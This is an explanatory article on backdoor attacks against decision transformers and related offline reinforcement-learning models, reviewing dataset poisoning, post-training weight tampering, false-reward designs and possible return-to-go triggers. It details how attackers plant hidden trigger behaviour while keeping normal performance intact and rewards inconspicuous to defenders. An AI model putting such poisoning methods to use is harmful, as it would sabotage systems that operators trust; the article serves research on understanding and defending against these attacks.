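# Backdoor attacks on decision transformers and other return-conditioned sequence models

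## Decision transformers, value-based learners and backdoors

A decision transformer is a neural network that learns from recordings of earlier behaviour to control an agent, such as a simulated robot or a video-game player. It has the architecture of a language model, but it predicts the next action in a record of states, actions and rewards instead of the next word in a text. An operator steers it by stating how much reward it should go on to collect. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and roboticists still build on it. In *Goal-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Multi-Goal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gajewski, Żurek and colleagues trained a version on recordings of a simulated robot arm. The model succeeded at picking up and placing objects in 97.8% of trials, although the rewards in its data showed only success or failure.

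A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The model works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it takes an action or series of actions that the attacker chose. Most published backdoor attacks on agents tamper with rewards during training, according to *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025). A decision transformer uses rewards in an unusual way, so these attacks may not work on it, but that would not necessarily make it safer.

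### Offline reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. At each timestep, the agent is in some state (such as a robot's joint angles and speeds), takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A complete run of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is its return. In the usual, online form, the agent tries actions and adjusts its policy based on the results.

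In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed set of recorded trajectories without interacting with the environment, and is deployed afterwards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) attributes the method's appeal partly to cost and safety, since live experiments are expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or medicine, and partly to the hope that large datasets will advance reinforcement learning as they did image and speech recognition.

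The recordings can come from any policy, including an unknown one. Many researchers take them from public collections. *Minari* (2026) describes one such library of 338 datasets, with 350,000 trajectories and 55 million steps, hosted on the Hugging Face hub, a site for sharing models and data. Anyone who trains on a downloaded dataset is trusting everyone who handled it earlier. The library publishes the script that generated each dataset, so a user could regenerate the data and compare, except where the data came from human demonstrations.

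### How a decision transformer works

Chen and colleagues rewrite each trajectory as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end of the trajectory. It replaces the reward because the operator needs actions that depend on future rewards.

Suppose a recorded trajectory has four steps, with rewards 2, 0, 3 and 1. The upper half of the table shows the resulting training data. The lower half shows a later run of the trained model, in which an operator asks for a return of 8.

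| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reward | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Return-to-go in the training data | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Return-to-go at deployment | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Reward received at deployment | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The training sequence is therefore 6, s₁, a₁, 4, s₂, a₂, 4, s₃, a₃, 1, s₄, a₄, where s stands for a state and a for an action. The reward of 3 at the third step appears only as the drop in return-to-go from 4 to 1.

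Each item in the sequence is a token. Returns, states and actions each have their own linear layer, which turns tokens into vectors of the same length, and the model adds a learned vector that marks the timestep. Attention layers then compute each output as a weighted average over the tokens before it, with weights that depend on the tokens' content. A causal mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero, so the model cannot use anything that came after an action to predict it.

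The model takes only the most recent K timesteps as input, where K is the length of its context window. Chen and colleagues used 20 steps for the simulated walking robots and 30 or 50 for Atari games. When the model chooses an action, the newest action does not exist yet, so a 20-step window holds 59 tokens instead of 60. The history matters a lot in some tasks. With a one-step window, the score on the game Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

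Training fits the recorded actions. For continuous actions, which are lists of real numbers such as motor torques, the loss over a window is the average squared error

loss = (1/K) · Σₜ ‖âₜ − aₜ‖²

where aₜ is the action in the recording and âₜ is the model's prediction from the returns-to-go and states up to step t and the actions before it. For discrete actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, cross-entropy replaces the squared error. In the example, the model predicts a₃ from the tokens 6, s₁, a₁, 4, s₂, a₂, 4, s₃. If a₃ is the single number 0.5 and the model outputs 0.3, that step adds 0.04 to the sum. The recorded actions thus play the part that labels play in image classification, as Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, put it. Rewards affect the loss only through the returns-to-go in the input.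 No part of the loss pushes the return upwards.

The true return-to-go is unknown at deployment because it depends on future rewards. The operator therefore supplies a requested total, and the control program subtracts each reward as it arrives. In the table, the request of 8 falls to 6 after a reward of 2, then to 5, then to 2, and the run ends with 7 earned and 1 outstanding. The procedure does not guarantee that the model will achieve the requested return, although Chen and colleagues found requested and achieved returns highly correlated on every task they tried. Their standard requests were 3,600 for Hopper, 5,000 for Walker and 6,000 for HalfCheetah.

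The decision transformer is therefore closely related to behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards. Chen and colleagues compared the two. On a set of robot-control datasets, the decision transformer's average score was within two points of that of a policy cloned from only the best tenth of the data, and well above that of a policy cloned from all of it. On Atari, where data were scarce, it did much better than the policy cloned from the best tenth, scoring 267.5 against 28.5 on the game Breakout. So it seems to pick out the behaviour that goes with a high return while still learning from the rest of the data.

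Later designs keep this scheme but change the network inside it, and two of them are attacked repeatedly in backdoor experiments. The Graph Decision Transformer (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) arranges the same tokens as a graph whose edges mark direct dependencies between returns, states and actions. The Decision ConvFormer (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) replaces attention with fixed filters that combine each token only with its neighbours from the current and previous timestep. Dai and colleagues group both with the decision transformer as "trajectory optimization models", though "return-conditioned sequence models" is a more literal name for the family.

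### Value-based learners

The older and more common kind of offline learner estimates values. A value Q(s, a) is the long-run reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and the policy prefers actions with high values. The learner trains Q by moving it towards the Bellman target

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action that the current policy would take there, and γ a discount factor slightly below 1. Take the third step of the example, with a reward of 3. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for the fourth step is 1, the target is 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9. One estimate thus feeds into another, and a reward works its way back to the actions that led up to it. The weak point offline is that a′ may be an action that no recording contains, so that a wildly optimistic estimate goes uncorrected. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative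 Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty that pushes down the values of actions the policy favours and pushes up those of actions in the data. Their method, CQL for short, is a standard point of comparison. For a value-based learner, then, a recorded action is something to evaluate. For a decision transformer it is something to reproduce whenever the state, the history and the requested return match.

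### What a backdoor has to do

A backdoor has to work when the trigger appears and stay out of sight when it does not. Dai and colleagues write the two aims as one quantity for the attacker to minimise. Leaving out the history and the returns-to-go, which the model also receives, it is

‖π̃(s + δ) − a†‖ + λ · ‖π̃(s) − π(s)‖

Here π is the clean policy, π̃ the backdoored one, δ the trigger added to the state, and a† the target action. The first term is small when the backdoored policy outputs the target action with the trigger present. The second is small when it behaves like the clean policy on ordinary input, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to this term.

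This formula describes an action-level backdoor, which is meant to produce one exact action. A policy-level backdoor is meant to produce a long-run behaviour, most often a low return, without specifying the individual actions. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. An action-level trigger makes the car turn sharply at a critical moment, while a policy-level trigger changes its destination from a school to a hospital without specifying the route.

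Ma and colleagues consider action-level backdoors better for the attacker. The attacker can switch one on and off at chosen timesteps and pursue a new aim by triggering it in a different pattern, whereas a policy-level backdoor needs retraining when the aim changes. They also note that a policy-level backdoor requires a victim with some memory, such as a recurrent network. A decision transformer meets this requirement more easily because its input already includes recent history.

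Action-level and policy-level attacks can overlap, because a series of triggered actions can add up to a longer course of behaviour. Dai and colleagues describe a car that misses its motorway exit, takes a side street and stops in a secluded place, with a separate trigger for each step. However, an action-level attack succeeds if the output matches the target action, even if the agent recovers a moment later, while a policy-level attack succeeds if the return falls, whichever actions caused the loss. A success rate from one kind of experiment therefore can't be compared directly with a loss of return from the other.

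### Points of entry

An attacker can plant a backdoor in the dataset before training, in the training loop, or in the finished weights, and each requires a different kind of access.

Dataset poisoning needs the least contact with the victim. The attacker alters or adds trajectories, publishes the result, and waits for someone to train on it. *BAFFLE* (2022) is the main example in offline reinforcement learning. The attacker needs write access to some of the data, but doesn't control which learning algorithm the victim picks or whether the victim filters the data first. Chen and colleagues warned in 2021 that training data might come from questionable sources and that "reward design by nefarious actors can potentially generate unintended behaviors", since the model acts on requested returns.

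An attacker inside the training loop changes experience while the agent is learning from it. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who can disturb the victim's observations and read and rewrite its replay buffer, the store of recent experience on which an online agent trains. This attacker can monitor how well the agent is learning the backdoor and adjust the false rewards accordingly. *BAFFLE* rules out most earlier attacks for the offline setting because they need access to the environment or the training process. An offline learner also has a training loop, but only an insider or an intruder could tamper with it.

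In the remaining route, the post-training attack, someone takes a working model, briefly retrains it to add the backdoor, and passes it on. *TrojanTO* describes an attack of this kind. The attacker needs write access to the weights and a handful of trajectories (Dai and colleagues used ten), but not the original dataset. Dai and colleagues give the examples of a compromised policy on a public model hub and an employee with legitimate access to a company's weights. They expect the threat to grow as models become too expensive to train from scratch and more users download them.

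Whichever route the attacker takes, someone must present the trigger once the model is deployed. Dai and colleagues assume an adversary who can alter the observations that reach the model. In a real robot, that would mean interfering with the sensors or the software that processes their data. Other triggers don't require this access. *BAFFLE* describes earlier work on traffic control in which the attacker drives one of the cars and activates the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down.

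### The test tasks

Nearly all the experiments use simulated tasks from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for offline learning. Each task pairs a dataset with a simulator for testing the trained policy. The table lists the six tasks that recur, with the sizes that Dai and colleagues report for the versions they used.

| Task | What the policy controls | Numbers in a state | Numbers in an action | Trajectories in the dataset |
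|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | A one-legged robot that hops forward | 11 | 3 | 3,213 |
| HalfCheetah | A two-legged robot that runs | 17 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | A two-legged robot that walks | 17 | 6 | 1,190 |
| AntMaze | A four-legged robot that walks to a goal location in a maze | 27 | 8 | 10,153 |
| Kitchen | A robot arm that moves a kettle, opens a microwave and so on | 59 | 9 | 600 |
| Pen | A robot hand that turns a pen to a set position | 45 | 24 | 3,754 |

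The datasets for the first three tasks come in several grades. "Medium" data come from a policy whose training stopped at about a third of an expert's score. "Medium-replay" data are all the experience collected while training that policy, and "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert runs in equal parts. AntMaze is harder in a different way, because it gives a reward only for reaching the goal. The Pen data that Dai and colleagues used mix human demonstrations with runs of a policy that imitates them.

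In these versions of the tasks, the state is a list of measurements rather than an image, so a trigger in the state is a change to a few of those numbers. Such a change has no obvious physical counterpart, and Dai and colleagues name image-based states as the next step for judging how realistic the threat is.

### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered tests in which the model outputs the target action. Dai and colleagues run 100 episodes, insert the trigger at a single step in each, and count a success only if every component of the action is within a set tolerance of the target. This criterion is harder to meet when the action has more components. If each component were within tolerance 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three of Hopper's components would be within tolerance in 86% of tests, but all 24 of Pen's would be in only 29%.

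Benign task performance (BTP) measures the attacker's other aim, which is to preserve the model's performance when the trigger is absent. Dai and colleagues divide the backdoored model's return without the trigger by the clean model's return and cap the result at 1. A clean Hopper policy in their experiments earns about 3,081, so a backdoored one that earns 2,773 has a BTP of 0.90. Ma and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different measure. They rescale the return between a lower and an upper bound, so a policy at the lower bound scores 0 instead of some fraction of the clean return.

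Both papers combine the two measures through their harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 · ASR · BTP / (ASR + BTP)

If a backdoor leaves normal behaviour intact (BTP of 1.0) but works in only a fifth of tests (ASR of 0.2), the arithmetic mean of the two scores is 0.6, which is misleadingly high for a poor attack. The harmonic mean, which stays low unless both scores are high, is 2 × 0.2 × 1.0 / 1.2, or 0.33.

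Dai and colleagues calculate the combined score for each training run and then average the scores, which can make their tables look inconsistent. Suppose three runs all have a BTP of 0.9, and the backdoor works every time in one run and never in the other two. The combined scores are 0.95, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.32. Calculating the score from the average ASR of 0.33 and the average BTP of 0.9 gives 0.49 instead. A large gap like this means that the attack worked in some runs and failed in others.

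### How much direct evidence exists

Little has been published on backdoors in decision transformers themselves. Dai and colleagues present *TrojanTO* as the first action-level attack on this family of models, and they name *BAFFLE*, an attack on offline learners in general, as the closest earlier work. More than a year later, *UBA-ORL* (September 2026), which presents another offline attack, still names only *TrojanTO* as an attack on decision transformers in its review of earlier work, and classifies it under online learning. Some newer attacks on offline learners target value-based methods instead. *CS-GBA* (2026), for example, aims to evade the penalties that conservative methods such as CQL place on unfamiliar actions. Comparing the two kinds of learner therefore also requires indirect evidence, such as Xu and colleagues' work on training data that contain errors but no trigger.

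## What a changed reward does in each kind of learner

In most backdoor attacks, the attacker records a high reward whenever the trigger is present and the agent takes the target action. This incentive should work on a value-based learner but not on a decision transformer, which is the main theoretical reason to expect poisoned data to affect the two families differently. False rewards can still affect a decision transformer through its returns-to-go.

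### The effect on a value-based learner

*BAFFLE* uses a typical method. The attacker selects some recorded steps, adds the trigger to each state, replaces the action with a bad one and writes in a high reward. Adding the trigger and lowering the reward of the recorded good action would not be enough. The learner would then choose that action less often, but nothing would lead it to favour the bad one.

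Suppose an attacker puts the trigger in the third state of a four-step trajectory with a reward of 1 at each step. If γ is 0.9 and the fourth step has an estimated value of 1, the Bellman target for the original third action is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If the attacker substitutes the target action and raises the reward to 4, the Bellman target becomes 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9. Training moves the estimate for the target action towards 4.9, and a policy that selects actions with high estimates will take that action when the trigger is present.

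The target action would be overvalued even without the false reward. The attacker changes the action in the record but never runs it, so the recorded next state is still the one that followed the original, sensible action. With the reward left at 1, both actions would have a value of 1.9, and the false reward raises the target action's value above that.

A false reward can also spread backwards to earlier steps. If the record of the second step lists the triggered state as the next state, the Bellman target for that step rises from 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 to 1 + 0.9 × 4.9 = 5.41. The agent then overvalues actions that lead to triggered states, which may disturb its ordinary behaviour.

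*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) analyses when this kind of reward manipulation fails. Earlier attacks mostly used fixed rewards of +c for the target action in a triggered state and −c for any other action. Suppose c is 1, the target action ends the episode, and some other action leads to a state worth 3. With γ at 0.9, the target action is worth 1 and the alternative is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so the learner accepts the penalty and ignores the trigger. A larger c would make the attack work in this case, but the paper proves that no fixed value of c achieves both of the attacker's aims in every environment. In one counterexample, the agent learns to take a slow route to its goal because it collects extra rewards in triggered states along the way.

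Their remedy is to account for the next state's value in the reward. In a triggered state, the attacker sets the reward to 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state. In the four-step example, the third reward becomes 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 for the target action and −0.9 for any other. The next state adds back 0.9, so the totals are 1 and 0, and the target action has the higher value whatever follows. The attacker also adjusts the previous step's reward to keep the values of ordinary states unchanged. Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best policy under these rewards always takes the target action when triggered and is otherwise still optimal for the original task. The proof assumes exact state values, but in practice the attacker has to estimate them from completed episodes. The researchers tested the attack on online learners and left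 offline ones to future work.

The false reward in this example, 0.1, is lower than the true reward of 1. So a false reward doesn't have to be large to be effective, and a defender who searches a dataset for unusually high rewards could miss it.

Offline value-based learners don't all fit this account. TD3+BC, one of the nine algorithms attacked in *BAFFLE*, adds a behaviour-cloning term to a value-based method, so it is trained both to evaluate a poisoned action and to imitate it. Other methods, such as CQL, are conservative about high value estimates, and according to *CS-GBA*, existing attacks typically struggle against them. A high false reward therefore doesn't guarantee success even against value-based learners, the family for which attackers devised it.

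### The effect on a decision transformer

For a poisoned step with a single-number action, a decision transformer's loss is

(â(returns-to-go, states with trigger, earlier actions) − a†)²

where a† is the target action and â is the model's prediction. The slope of this loss with respect to the prediction is 2(â − a†), which contains no reward. Each training update pushes the prediction towards a† by an amount that depends on how far off it is. A reward of 4 and a reward of −4 produce the same push for the same error.

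What the reward does change is the returns-to-go in the input. The table shows the four-step trajectory before and after three different edits.

| Rewards | Returns-to-go | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Nothing |
| 1, 1, 4, 1 | 7, 6, 5, 1 | Third reward raised by 3 |
| 1, −2, 4, 1 | 4, 3, 5, 1 | Third reward raised by 3, second lowered by 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | All reward moved to the last step |

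Raising the third reward from 1 to 4 adds 3 to the return-to-go of each of the first three steps. The fourth step's return-to-go doesn't change. The recorded actions also stay the same unless the attacker changes them separately.

When the model predicts the third action, it receives returns-to-go of 7, 6 and 5 instead of 4, 3 and 2. They still fall by 1 at each step, and each is 3 higher, just as if the operator had requested a slightly higher return. The false reward shows up only in the later drop from 5 to 1, after the model has chosen the triggered action.

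An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how differently the two families depend on individual rewards, although it involved no attack. In three Hopper datasets, they moved all of each trajectory's reward to its final step, as in the last row of the table. This keeps each trajectory's total the same but changes nearly every individual reward. They then compared the decision transformer with CQL on a scale where an expert scores 100.

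| Hopper dataset | Decision transformer, original rewards | Decision transformer, delayed rewards | CQL, original rewards | CQL, delayed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 107.6 | 107.3 | 111.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium | 67.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 5.2 |
| Medium-replay | 82.7 | 78.5 | 48.6 | 2.0 |

CQL collapsed, as expected of a method that has to pass the final reward back through a long chain of Bellman updates. The decision transformer lost at most seven points. Its returns-to-go changed a great deal within each trajectory, but they still separated good trajectories from bad ones. The experiment didn't change any trajectory's total reward, so it doesn't show how the model would perform if altered rewards made a bad trajectory look like a good one.

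### Towards or away from the requested return

A decision transformer reproduces an action when its inputs, which include a target return, match those in training. Editing a reward changes the return attached to the poisoned example, so the edit helps the attacker if it brings that return closer to the one the operator will request.

Suppose the operator asks for a return of 4 and the agent earns 1 at each step. The return-to-go at the third step will be 2, the same as in the unedited record. Raising the third reward in the record to 4 raises the poisoned example's return-to-go to 5, so it no longer matches the value the model will receive. If the operator asks for 7 instead, the model will receive 5 at the third step, and the poisoned example will match. An adjusted reward of the kind Rathbun and colleagues use, such as 0.1 at the third step, would lower the example's return-to-go from 2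 to 1.1.

Requested returns are often higher than those in the data. Chen and colleagues based most of their requests for the walking robots on expert performance, and for the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest they requested about five times the highest return in the dataset. In "medium" data, most recorded returns-to-go will be below the requested return, so raising a reward will usually move the poisoned example closer to the request.

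A small change to one reward barely alters a return-to-go of several thousand. On Walker2d, the standard requested return is 5,000, and a clean decision transformer trained by Dai and colleagues earned about 3,366. Adding 3 to one reward closes less than 0.2% of that gap. An attacker would have to add 3 to the reward at about 545 steps of a 1,000-step run to close it completely. A single false reward of 1,634 would also close it, but would be easy to spot because typical rewards are around 3 or 4. *BAFFLE* avoids conspicuous values by setting the false reward at the 75th percentile of the rewards in the dataset. Dai and colleagues used a reward of 4 when they applied that attack to Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

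Large edits also have a drawback for the attacker, because they relabel the earlier, unpoisoned steps. In the example, the first two actions now carry returns-to-go of 7 and 6, although the run earned only 4. Enough edits like this would teach the model to respond to a high target return with mediocre behaviour, even without the trigger. That would lower benign task performance and might alert the victim. In the third row of the first table, the attacker avoids this by lowering the second reward by the amount added to the third, which changes only the return-to-go at the triggered step. This is the undiscounted version of the correction that Rathbun and colleagues make to the preceding reward.

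Under some conditions, false rewards might plant a backdoor in a decision transformer without changing the recorded actions, because the model uses returns to separate good play from bad. For example, a game might have four buttons and a dataset with 100 triggered steps, each with a return-to-go of 50. The player happened to press the target button in 25 of them. The attacker adds 20 to the reward in those 25 steps and subtracts 20 in the other 75, which changes the returns-to-go to 70 and 30. The player now presses the target button in every triggered step with a return-to-go of 70, so the model can learn to press it when given the trigger and that return.

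This attack works only if the shift in return-to-go is large compared with the natural variation. If the returns-to-go at triggered steps naturally ranged from 0 to 1,000, a shift of 20 either way would be hard to distinguish from that variation. The attack also needs recordings in which someone took the target action. With continuous actions, where the target might be six exact motor torques, there would be almost none, and the attacker would have to write the action into the data. An attacker could also use an unusual return-to-go as the trigger, without changing the state.

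### The direct test

Dai and colleagues tested whether the reward matters by varying it while they planted a backdoor. They started from trained models of all three architectures (the decision transformer, the Graph Decision Transformer and the Decision ConvFormer). They used a variant of their attack that adds the trigger to every state in the poisoned copy of a window of recorded steps, instead of to just one state. The trigger occupied the eighth, ninth and tenth numbers of the state, and training alternated between adjusting the trigger's values and adjusting the model. The target action was 1 in every component, for example full torque in the same direction at every joint.

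Dai and colleagues then replaced the rewards in the poisoned data with various preset values and tracked attack success rate and benign task performance during training. On both Walker2d and Hopper, the curves for different reward values followed the same course. They concluded that reward manipulation has a negligible effect on these models and left it out of their final attack.

The result agrees with the theory but may be less informative than it looks. A false reward reaches the model only if someone recalculates the returns-to-go after the edit, and Dai and colleagues don't report doing this. If they didn't, the model received the same inputs and target actions under every reward setting, so the curves could have differed only by chance. The experiment would then have confirmed how the training program works without testing how sensitive the model is to false rewards. If they did recalculate,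 the experiment shows the more interesting result that the shifts in return-to-go made no difference to this attack.

The choice of target action also limits the test. An action with 1 in every component is at the edge of the allowed range. Such actions are easy to plant, perhaps because a model can overshoot in that direction without missing. In a separate comparison of target actions, Dai and colleagues found success rates of 1.000 on Hopper and 0.993 on Walker2d for this target, but 0.513 and 0.110 for an action of all zeros. When an attack already succeeds nearly every time, a helpful change in the reward can barely raise the success rate.

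The curves partly address this objection because they include the early stages of training, when success should still have been well below its ceiling. If a reward had sped up the learning of the backdoor, the effect should have been visible there. A harder target would still have made a better test. On Walker2d, the same variant of the attack succeeded in 75% of tests against the decision transformer and 36% against the Graph Decision Transformer, averaged over three target actions, two of them in the interior of the range. Success could have risen well above those rates, but Dai and colleagues did not report varying the reward in these cases.

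The method of attack matters too. Dai and colleagues tuned the trigger's values to draw out the target action and trained the model on a loss that measured its error on that action. A small offset in the return-to-go would probably have little effect against such strong pressure. Someone who poisons a dataset in advance can do neither of these things to the victim's model, so the return-to-go could matter more there.

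### Backdoors without false rewards

There is better evidence than this test that an attack can work without false rewards. The final version of Dai and colleagues' attack leaves the returns-to-go unchanged and still succeeds in about 72% of tests, averaged over the three architectures, six tasks and three target actions. For the decision transformer on Walker2d, the success rate is 99%. If they kept the standard requested return of 5,000, the backdoor worked despite the mismatch between recorded and requested returns. In *BAFFLE*'s dataset-poisoning experiments, behaviour cloning was also vulnerable, even though it ignores rewards.

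Dai and colleagues describe existing attacks based on reward manipulation as largely ineffective against these models, and they attribute this to both sequence modelling and network size. The argument from the loss function supports only the first explanation, since a tiny network trained to copy actions would be just as unaffected by the reward. The argument also applies only to attacks that rely on the reward alone. The attack in *BAFFLE* changes the state, action and reward together, so even if the reward has no effect, the model still trains on a trigger paired with a bad action and can learn the backdoor from that pairing.

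Attackers do not need false rewards to backdoor a decision transformer. This therefore does not suggest that the models are hard to backdoor, and in one respect it makes the attack easier. The attacker has one fewer quantity to alter, does not need to estimate how large a false reward must be, and leaves no suspicious reward for a defender to find.

In another respect, the attacker loses a useful tool. A value-based learner can switch from one action to another as soon as the estimates change order, so a larger reward can make up for a weak signal elsewhere. A decision transformer has no such lever. Suppose the trigger is so faint that the model can't tell triggered states from ordinary ones, and the target action accompanies a fraction p of these examples. The prediction that minimises the squared error is the average

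â = p · a† + (1 − p) · a

where a is the ordinary action. If p is 0.1, a is 0.2 and a† is 1, the model outputs 0.28, which is a failed attack and slightly worse ordinary behaviour. If the returns-to-go are equally uninformative, no reward will change that output. In the same position, a value-based learner with the estimates from the earlier example, 4.9 against 1.9, would take the target action all the time, and the victim would soon notice.

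To succeed against a decision transformer, the attacker therefore has to raise p or make the triggered states easier to tell apart. An attacker who controls training can also give the poisoned examples their own loss term. On the three walking and hopping tasks, Dai and colleagues found that this raised the attack success rate to 67%, from 47% when the poisoned examples were mixed into the ordinary loss. An attacker who can only alter a dataset can't change the loss, so must rely on the number of poisoned examples and the choice of trigger.

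## Return-to-go tokens as triggers

A decision transformer receives returns-to-go at deployment as well as in training, so an attacker could put the trigger in them without altering the state. The model would behave normally for most requested returns and take the target action when given a particular value or pattern of values. Value-based learners usually have no such input, so this would be a weakness specific to return-conditioned models.

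There is almost no direct evidence on whether a return-to-go trigger would work. Searches of the preprint literature found no experiment that planted such a backdoor, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Dai and colleagues add their trigger only to the newest state in the context window. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for reinforcement learning agents, divides triggers into instant ones, such as a patch of pixels, and sequential ones, such as a series of actions over four timesteps. Neither category covers a requested return. *RAT* (2024) attacks a trained decision transformer without a backdoor, but also by disturbing observations. The case for or against this kind of trigger therefore depends on who can set the return-to-go token and how much it affects the model's actions.

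### Who controls the token

Published backdoor attacks assume an adversary who controls observations, but the return-to-go depends on the operator's request and the incoming rewards. On a robot, for example, someone who can tamper with a camera can alter the observed states but can't necessarily change the requested return, which might come from a settings file.

An attacker without access to the requested return could tamper with the reward signal, or cause events that earn or lose reward. A false reward shifts every later return-to-go, just as raising the requested return by 500 makes every later return-to-go 500 higher if the rewards stay the same. The trigger would then stay on for the rest of the run, which might suit a policy-level backdoor but not one meant to produce a single action at a chosen moment. To switch the trigger on for one step, the attacker would need to write to the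 model's input directly.

The trigger could also go off by accident. Suppose an operator requests a return of 5,000 on Walker2d and the agent earns 3,400. The return-to-go falls from 5,000 to 1,600 and passes close to every value in between, so a trigger value of 3,000 would activate the backdoor in every ordinary run. The attacker would have to choose a value outside the usual path or a pattern that doesn't normally occur. For example, a return-to-go can't rise if rewards are never negative, so a sudden rise would be distinctive. But the control program could easily catch it by recalculating the correct value from the original request and a trusted log of rewards.

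*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes later variants in which a neural network predicts a suitable return-to-go, so the operator no longer sets it. If that network reads the state, an attacker who controls observations may be able to influence the return-to-go. The attacker would still have to find a change in the state that makes the network output the trigger value, and might do better to use the state itself as the trigger.

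### Why a low request is not a backdoor

A decision transformer should perform worse when the operator asks for a lower return. Chen and colleagues found that achieved returns matched requested returns almost exactly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, the model could sometimes respond usefully to requests for returns above the highest in its training data. This control has legitimate uses, such as adjusting a computer opponent's skill to suit the player.

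A clean model can earn a lower return when its return-to-go token changes, or behave strangely when the requested return is extreme, so neither result shows that a model has a backdoor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that too low a target may lead the agent to imitate mediocre trajectories, while too high a target may take the model outside the range of its data.

A test for a return-to-go trigger should compare the suspect model with a clean model that receives the same token. If a requested return of zero makes a walking robot fall in 60% of runs under the clean model and 65% under the suspect one, at most five percentage points could be due to a backdoor, and that difference might be chance. A stronger sign of a backdoor would be a model that walks normally at requested returns of 3,000 and 3,200 but at 3,100 outputs one specific action unrelated to walking.

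This also limits what an attacker would gain from a backdoor. Someone who controls the requested return can already set it to zero, which may do enough damage if the model follows requests. A backdoor would also let them force a specific action, or cause harm with a request that looks reasonable.

### How strongly the token affects behaviour

Later studies found that the return-to-go gave much weaker control than Chen and colleagues had found. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained a decision transformer on varied recordings of a simulated four-legged robot, then requested a range of returns. Whatever the request, the return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero, because the robot earned the requested return and then kept behaving as it had before.

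They also measured attention in the model's first layer, where the token that predicts the action attended mostly to states and little to returns-to-go. Their own architecture processes returns-to-go separately to force the model to use them. One component attends only to returns-to-go, and another uses the current return-to-go to rescale each state and action token. On the four-legged robot, this architecture reduced the average gap between requested and achieved returns from 23.2 to 3.5, on a scale where the lowest request is 0 and the highest is 100.

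Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, measured the same mismatch over a wider range of requests and found that the request had almost no effect on decision transformers on HalfCheetah. Their method, Q-Align DT, shifts the returns-to-go during training and penalises the model if a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. The table gives the root-mean-square gap between requested and achieved scores, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. QT adds a value-maximising term to the decision transformer's loss.

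| Dataset | Decision transformer | Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | QT | Q-Align DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.4 | 6.5 | 39.7 | 10.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 18.7 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 6.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| Mean of nine datasets | 21.4 | 18.6 | 34.2 | 9.0 |

The HalfCheetah results seem to contradict Chen and colleagues, who reported a near-perfect match on medium-replay data. The range of requests may explain much of the difference. A decision transformer trained on those data scores about 37 at best, but Yang and Zhang requested scores up to the expert level. If their requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the error would be about 29 for a model that matched requests exactly up to 37 and then levelled off, and about 32 for a model that always scored 37. The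 measured error of 30.9 lies between the two, so it doesn't show whether the model follows requests within the range of its data. Tanaka and colleagues kept their requests within that range and found an average error of only 7.2 on the same dataset.

On HalfCheetah's medium data, Tanaka and colleagues found an error of 36.9 for the decision transformer and 36.3 for their own design. The data comes from a single policy, so its returns probably vary little, and a model can't learn much about a token that hardly changes.

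The hybrids follow the requested return least closely. Yang and Zhang explain that a value-maximising term often pushes the policy towards the highest-valued actions regardless of the requested return. Such a term might also weaken a return-to-go trigger, unless the attacker's false rewards made the target action look valuable.

### What a second control token adds

Some sequence models have a token for safety as well as one for return. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) assigns a cost to unsafe events and gives the model a cost-to-go, the sum of costs from the current step onwards. At deployment, the operator sets a safety budget, and the program subtracts each cost from it as it occurs. Operators with different budgets can therefore use the same model, whereas earlier methods fixed the budget before training.

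Liu and colleagues observed that simply adding this token to a decision transformer "can hardly ensure safety in practice", so they made further changes, including a policy that outputs a probability distribution over actions. The difficulty arises partly because the two tokens can conflict. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, warn that an unrealistically high return request may lead the model to favour reward and break its safety constraints. They also found severe violations when a Constrained Decision Transformer with several budgets was given combinations absent from its training data. To address this, they trained a module that sets the return-to-go to fit the budgets.

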